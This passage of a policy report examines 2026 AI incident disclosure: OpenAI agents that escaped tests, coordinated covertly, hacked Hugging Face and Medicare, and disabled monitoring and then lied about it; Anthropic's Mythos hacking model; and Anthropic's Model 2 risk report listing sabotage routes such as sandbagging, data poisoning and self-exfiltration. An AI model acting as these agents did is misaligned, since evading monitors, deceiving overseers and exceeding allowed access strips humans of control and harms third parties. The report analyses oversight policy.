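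Data breach laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the breach, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. At Hugging Face the agents reached five customer datasets, so any duty to notify customers would have been Hugging Face's, not OpenAI's. In the Medicare case, Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)), so these laws would not have required a notice.

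California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the Medicare breach would also have fallen short of its threshold. A later case comes closer to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This looks like deception that undermines a developer's controls, but the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

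A broader law might have produced earlier reports. Suppose California had required labs to report escaped agents even when nobody was hurt. The result depends on which event started the clock:

- If it started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the 15 days would have ended on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's own announcement.
- If it started on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72 hours would have ended on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face.
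- If it started in late May, a report would have been due around June 10, before either break-in.

So the choice of trigger matters more than the length of the deadline. Even the July 8 report would have helped only if OpenAI had understood the incident. Its responders knew that agents had compromised an internal service, but not how the agents were working together, so a hurried report might have described little more than an outage.

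In the Medicare case, a report to California's Office of Emergency Services might not have reached the Australian government, because the office doesn't have to warn victims. The EU's code has the same gap, since its incident reports go to the AI Office. To help in a case like Australia's, a rule would have to require labs to notify the victim. It would also have to require them to search their logs, because a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if nobody discovers the break-in.

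No existing duty would clearly have required earlier disclosure of the 19 published cases. At most, some might have appeared in the confidential summaries of internal use that large developers send to California.

### METR's investigation

On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three read messages and files that agents had exchanged, more than 70,000 in all, and used AI to analyse about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

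The outside reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the hacking test was scored. This finding corrected an important part of OpenAI's first statement, which had said that the models were after the test's solutions. About 7% of the records the reviewers evaluated also contained actions that the agents had disguised, though only on a small scale. Disguised actions make a lab's account harder to check, because the logs are the main evidence.

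The terms of the investigation limited what the investigators could verify. OpenAI chose the dates and questions. The scope excluded the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so neither report is an endorsement of the other.

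OpenAI was also more cooperative than it had to be. It first invited the researchers for two days, then brought them back twice and gave them better data after they pointed out gaps. But Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Investigators who need to be invited back will always have that worry, unlike American air crash investigators, who don't need an airline's permission.

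METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the lab's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts quickly. This fits with how OpenAI's account changed during the summer. An early report can alert people to the danger, but it shouldn't be treated as the final explanation of the cause.

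### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a much older doctrine about harm to the community. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders,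 and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

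Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, and a lab that publishes nothing gives prosecutors less to quote. If labs draw that lesson from the suit, voluntary disclosure could decline. But the statement Boone quotes doesn't explain the gap between 27 and more than 80, some of which could come from definitions or from cases still under review. The court has not tested the allegations.

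The state seeks orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count misleading statements or the customers they reached, which might make the total far larger. Under the first method of counting, though, the penalty for all 80 would be less than half the $1 million maximum that California's AI law sets for failing to report one covered incident.

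The state got the larger number by investigating, as the European Commission has been trying to do.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

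1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems

These would have addressed part of what went wrong at OpenAI. A team that saw agents misbehaving in May would have had a route to the board, and directors might have taken warnings more seriously than the executives reportedly did.

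Under OpenAI's four commitments, reports go no further than its board. The company does not promise to tell the government, a victim or the public about an incident, and the commitments set no deadline. OpenAI could have followed all four and still not told Australia until September. The outside auditor reports to the company, whereas Illinois will require a published summary of its audits.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports. According to the text, some of the measures might eventually become law.

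### The Super Intelligence Force

Days later, Trump announced a task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, alongside Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

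In mid-October the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and ordered a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael's job is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems.

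The warning doesn't define "delayed". A lab that tells officials after three weeks can't know whether it has complied, and officials would struggle to justify punishing it. Federal agencies have defined a control incident in their voluntary guidance, and the reporting system could use that definition. It would still need a deadline and a way to make reluctant labs report.

The administration is looking for leverage in powers it already has. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that the task force is focusing on current law. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls* reports that Michael would use tools including export controls against labs that do not cooperate. Export controls could do a lab serious harm, but they are poorly suited to punishing a late report. Officials would probably save them for serious defiance, and labs can guess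 that.

The 120 days end on February 12, 2027. In early December, the task force was still working, and its remit reportedly included how labs should report incidents and how the federal government should respond (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Until it finishes, reporting to the government remains largely voluntary.

### The bill on evading oversight

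Members of Congress demanded urgent action after the July attack, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. A separate Senate proposal would impose a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. Congress had passed neither by December.

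Of the disclosure triggers proposed so far, an attempt to evade oversight best fits OpenAI's 2026 incidents. It doesn't require an injury or a billion dollars of damage, so it could have applied in May, when agents got onto the internet against OpenAI's instructions. It fits the Medicare breach less well, because an agent can enter someone else's system without trying to hide from its own developer.

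The hard part of a federal law would be the exemption for testing, which would need to be something like California's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception. But the attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, so the exemption should end, and the lab should have to report, once an agent reaches a system that the lab did not set up for it.

### What incidents reveal about capabilities

Incidents can reveal abilities that test scores miss. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores, so anyone reading only the results would have seen only failed tasks. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which a test of separate agents is not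 designed to measure.

The attack also revealed to the public that a new model existed and what it could do. The model, a prototype behind most of the attack, was for a small number of OpenAI's researchers, so it would not have had a system card or a transparency report under California's law.

The attack is better evidence of what the models could do than of what customers should expect. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards for the test, and later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A lack of incidents proves even less, because a capable model may never have had a reason to attack anyone.

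Counts of incidents, like counts of drug reactions, are hard to interpret without a total to compare them with. More than 80 losses of control might be a lot or a few, depending on how many tests OpenAI ran, and a single set of hacking tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents. The count also depends on how closely a lab monitors its tests. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the July tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A lab that monitors everything will report more incidents than a careless one, so regulators should ask for the number of runs and the share that the lab monitored.

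Incident reports would also miss abilities that leave no trace outside the lab. If a model in testing correctly explained how to make a pathogen more contagious, there would be no incident to report.

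## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced before release

A lab can also report a dangerous ability before it causes an incident. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said it would not put the model on general sale, and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. California's law probably required a published report once outside companies were using the model, but Anthropic itself decided to restrict access and chose who would get it.

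### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

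After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

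The attacks were also cheap. The model took under a day, at a cost of less than $2,000, to develop one exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

Readers had to take much of this on trust because Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe the more than 99% of flaws that had no fix yet. But outside security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

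### Who heard first

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco make chips and network equipment. The others were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

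Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but did not say when those talks began. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company briefed officials in the US and the UK.

Anthropic withheld the model and the details of the unfixed flaws, but published a 244-page system card. It had never published one for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The partners' findings also stayed inside the programme at first. In May Anthropic changed its confidentiality rules to let partners share findings with other companies and the public. Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for the original confidentiality rules.

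### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have long reported software flaws through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and sets a deadline, typically 90 days. The finder publishes the details once the maintainer has released a fix or the deadline has passed. The delay gives users a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report.

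Anthropic followed this routine for individual flaws. It told maintainers first and promised to publish the details of the flaws it had mentioned within 135 days of reporting them. Until then, it published a cryptographic hash of each one, as suggested above for secret test plans.

But maintainers couldn't keep up. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629. All the reports made by May 22 were more than 135 days old by then. Even if every fix had gone to one of those flaws, the number without a known fix would be:

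1,596 − 629 = 967

Some of the 967 may be false alarms or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. For the rest, Anthropic had to choose between publishing details that attackers could use and missing its deadline. In June the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication, although the extra 45 days might explain the delay.

Anthropic will nevertheless shorten its deadlines in 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will normally have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others, and 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's timelines are open-ended by default. A month is not long for volunteers who maintain free software. But other models can now find the same flaws, so a flaw is likely to stay secret for less time and a long delay protects users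 less.

A fix can also reveal how to exploit the flaw it corrects. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without help when given a public notice of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it. Anthropic will therefore generally wait another 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

The routine doesn't work as well for the ability itself. Maintainers can fix a flaw, but nobody can issue a patch that stops AI models from being good at hacking. Anthropic also reversed the usual order by announcing that every major operating system had serious flaws while most of those flaws were still unpatched. There was also no fixed date for releasing the model to the public. By June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

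Anthropic's older proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, suggests that labs use a similar process to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. This would work well for a technique that bypasses several labs' safeguards, because each lab could fix its own. It would be less useful for a new capability, which rivals might try to copy.

### What a disclosure can give away

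Besides the details of particular flaws, announcing a dangerous capability can reveal four things, which carry very different risks of proliferation.

| What outsiders get | What Anthropic gave away | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the ability is possible | Everything, with test scores | Low |
| The way the lab obtained it | Only that it came from general improvements | High for a full recipe, low for what Anthropic said |
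| A way to draw it out of existing models | A simple method for finding flaws | Medium, and high if existing models can carry out the whole attack |
| The model itself | Access for about 50 organisations | Very high for open access, medium for supervised access |

By announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic revealed that a model could have such hacking abilities. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which every leading lab was already pursuing. OpenAI had a model with comparable abilities within five months, and its work on coding would probably have led there without the announcement. Such news matters more when an ability is surprising, because rivals learn that a neglected line of research works. The news also shows spies which company's model to steal.

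**How the lab obtained it.** Detailed training methods would let other developers skip years of trial and error, and a lab cannot take them back once they are published. Only developers with enough computing power could use them at first, but Barnett's estimates suggest that this barrier falls quickly. Anthropic's statement that it used no special training is far less detailed, but rivals can learn from it that they don't need special training either.

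If a lab published how to draw a capability out of existing models, attackers could use the information the same day, without training anything. Carlini and colleagues described the set-up they used to search for flaws, and added that Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. They wanted defenders to start searching immediately, but attackers could read the same advice. The harm was limited because Opus 4.6 rarely managed to write an exploit. Publishing a prompt that made a model already on sale carry out whole attacks would be much more dangerous. The lab could block the prompt on its own servers, but nobody could block it on copies of a model whose weights were public.

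People with access to Mythos Preview may not need security skills to build an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a remote computer, and found a complete working exploit the next morning. Limited access is safer than releasing the weights because the lab can monitor customers who use the model on its servers and cut them off. But each new partner adds employees who might misuse the model or lose their passwords.

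By these ratings, Anthropic was right to publish the scores and restrict the model. The case for giving advice on using existing models was weaker, but defenders outside the programme had little else to work with.

### OpenAI's disclosure of uncertainty

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition. A model is at the Critical level if it can do either of these things:

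- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. It told a journalist first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

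If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, the public might have heard much later. On September 3, 27 days after the warning, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and the company released the model that day. Along with the early warning, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. That post also cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason, so Astra's abilities were not the only cause.

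The August 7 statement contained no test scores or date by which OpenAI expected to know more. "Cannot rule out" could easily become standard wording that labs attach to every new model, like the generic warnings in a prospectus. A useful notice of uncertainty would include the tests the lab had run, how close the model came to the threshold, and when the next results were due. The public version could leave out the scores.

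### Early access for US security agencies

The US Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all joined by June, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a new process with four main steps:

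1. A lab asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

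Trump's AI executive order creates a voluntary review window for frontier models that lasts at most 30 days and gives the government no veto, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

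If a lab had followed this process with a model like Mythos Preview, the NSA could have tested it before Google or Microsoft received it. But the process starts only if the lab asks, and the lab can't check the classified threshold itself. The test also covers only hacking, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model.

The government soon used stronger powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks after the controls, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared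 with officials. The government agreed to a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the process is "voluntary" in name only.

These events could discourage labs from reporting. A lab that volunteers bad news about a model may lose the right to sell it, even though it might have avoided attention until launch by saying nothing. But reports do little good if officials can't act on them. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, though it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever that power is used.

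The administration finalized the process in early August but had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the process covers, who has access to the document, and whether labs may still share models with foreign governments. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed the process, so the big labs know the rules and their smaller rivals may not. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government keep its hacking tests secret but publish a rough screen based on computing power or ability. This would let developers know whether to expect a review while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

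### What labs promise to tell governments

Labs' safety policies commit them to less than they have sometimes done. The pledges by Anthropic and Google DeepMind described earlier apply only under certain conditions. In its August statement, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra but did not name them. None of these promises sets a deadline or specifies what the government will receive.

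Labs can also stop cooperating when they choose. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 test runs. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny, and the unpublished US rules may have played a part. But the institute lost the chance to find problems for Anthropic to fix before launch.

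### The case against secrecy

Restricting a model leaves many defenders without the best tool for finding their own flaws. A hospital or a small software firm may face attackers with similar models before it gets access to the restricted one. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued against confining advanced hacking abilities to a "small number of selected organizations". OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had an interest in saying so, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

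A vague announcement can also leave rival labs unaware that their own models may have the same ability, because they don't know which tests would reveal it. Anthropic reduced that problem by giving figures and methods instead of only calling the model "dangerous."

Another objection is that the company decides whom to protect. Several of Anthropic's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The partners were sensible choices because so much of the world runs on their software, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether a less well-connected organisation needed access more.

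The usual defense of the restriction is that the software industry needed time to prepare, as the developer Simon Willison argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). When the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had access to the model. Wider access would also have helped attackers more than maintainers, because thousands of reported flaws were still waiting to be fixed.

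That reply justifies restricting access temporarily, but it becomes weaker as other labs release similar models. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it introduced three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. The reply doesn't show that a company should choose the first recipients by itself. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects of this kind.

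Under the June order, the government helps to choose trusted partners, which creates a separate risk of political favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other party's. Published criteria for choosing partners, such as how many people depend on an organisation's software and how quickly it can release fixes, would make favouritism by a company or a government easier to spot without helping attackers.

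## Models used inside the lab: Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic gave about 50 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so some people outside the company could judge it for themselves. Model 2, a later and stronger model, is for internal use only. The public learned of it on August 14, 2026, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the company said it had no plans to release the model.

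### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing risk reports online. Anthropic may redact sensitive details, such as its training methods. The reports come out every three to six months, and the August one is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

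Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Anthropic found it a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Despite this heavy use, the company described Model 2 to Axios as one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release.

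Anthropic also published scores on CoBench, an internal test of 449 real research and engineering problems from its own work. Lü (2026) describes the test in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. With 449 problems, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, so Model 2's lead over both is probably real, but the gap between the two Mythos models may be due to chance.

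On a second measure, which combines many tests of general ability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of normal progress and guesses that Anthropic did not try to give Model 2 a full set of general skills. If that is right, public test scores would not have shown most of what made the model useful to the lab, which is a problem for any rule that relies on such tests to track internal models.

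### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from very low in February to low in August. This is the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

Mowshowitz lists the eight ways Anthropic thinks this could happen. A model could do six of them even if no customer used it: deliberately underperform in safety research, undermine particular safety projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. The other two involve other AI developers and governments.

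Anthropic splits the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it reasons as follows:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Much also depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are bad at doing harm covertly. If a model can't plan sabotage without leaving signs in its written reasoning or its actions, monitors have a good chance of catching the sabotage. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail.

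Anthropic reasoned that the claims added up to a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. Axios and SiliconANGLE attribute the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Both explanations could be true, since Anthropic's models had broken into real systems and the company's own monitoring had not detected the break-ins.

Anthropic also had to decide whether its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, a lab uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes 9 times as much progress overall. Two such years in one would be:

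9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because experiments still need chips and time. Staff could be four times as productive, as Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, without progress becoming twice as fast.

Anthropic concluded in August that the threshold had not been met, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests can no longer measure gains. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted in February that ruling out its research threshold was getting harder and more subjective. Most of its tests were already at their ceiling, so the February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

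CoBench is better evidence than a survey because Model 2's score leaves the next model plenty of room to improve. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. But the company wrote the test, chose the pass mark and can change the threshold, which it had reworded since February. Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Eighty days after the risk report, Anthropic added to its prospectus the warning that it might soon cross this threshold.

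### Why release-based duties miss such a model

System cards, California's transparency reports and the EU code's model reports are all tied to release, so a model that stays inside the lab doesn't trigger any of them, however much the staff use it. The quarterly summaries under the state laws do cover internal use, but they are confidential.

Releasing a model increases some dangers because customers can misuse it, but the six kinds of sabotage that need no customers become possible as soon as staff give the model real work. A system card published months later, when the lab releases a product, would come too late to help. Charnock and colleagues add that such a card may describe only how internal models helped build that product, and leave out their other work, such as testing models or doing research.

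Anthropic's risk report disclosed another internal failure that no product launch would have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting accidentally switched off the filters that stop its models giving dangerous biological information. The error affected about 50,000 outside contractors and roughly 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off logging, so the company's normal monitoring missed the error for almost a year, Lü reports. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report, and notes that most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

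Lü sees the report as a message to investors before the share sale, and thinks its talk of danger helped to prove that Anthropic was still ahead. Mowshowitz gives the company more credit because it revealed alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. Both views are plausible, since news of a stronger model may well have helped to sell shares, but news of an eleven-month failure in the bioweapon filters surely didn't help.

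Even a lab that reports voluntarily can leave long gaps between disclosures. The August report covered the period up to July 15. If Anthropic had put a new model into heavy use on July 16, and the next report had covered the following six months and come out a month later, the public would have waited seven months to hear of it. Anthropic can publish updates on individual models between reports, but it decides when.

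The gap matters more if labs keep their best models to themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios in November 2026, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

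OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models are from the Axios account, but Anthropic's reply is a good argument against tying disclosure to release. Under release-based rules, a lab that decides a model is too dangerous to sell owes the public less information about it than about a safer model that it sells.

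### What labs could report instead

Charnock and colleagues list questions for labs to answer about their internal models, grouped into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table gives one question from each group, with the reasons for and against answering it.

| Question | What outsiders would learn | What the answer could give away | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** Is the model a variant of a public one? | What safety training it probably had | That the lab has started a new training run | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
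| **Usage:** What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Whether errors or sabotage could slip into the next model | How the lab uses AI in training, and how little it supervises it | Publish a summary, and give trusted outsiders the details |
| **Safety mitigations:** How has the lab tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Whether the safeguards withstand attack | Ways to get round them | Publish a redacted account, and send the full one by secure transfer |
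| **Governance:** Which uses does the lab prohibit? | Whether it has considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights | Gaps in its rules | Let outside reviewers see the rules in confidence |

The question about model families matters for Model 2 because Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's claim that widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely only on the assumption that Model 2 resembles other Claude models. A short delay in answering would do the public little harm. But if the lab never releases a model, the delay needs a fixed end date, because there is no launch to end it.

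The share of changes that experts review could be misleading, because an engineer who reads every line and one who approves an AI's summary would both count as reviewers. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask how the changes are reviewed. This is one of the four disclosures they would prioritise, because it would reveal a lot with little burden on labs. The others are how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and which worrying behaviours the lab monitors and how it would respond. They admit that a regulator may still object to what a lab reports privately, but argue that labs gain by finding problems before they become incidents.

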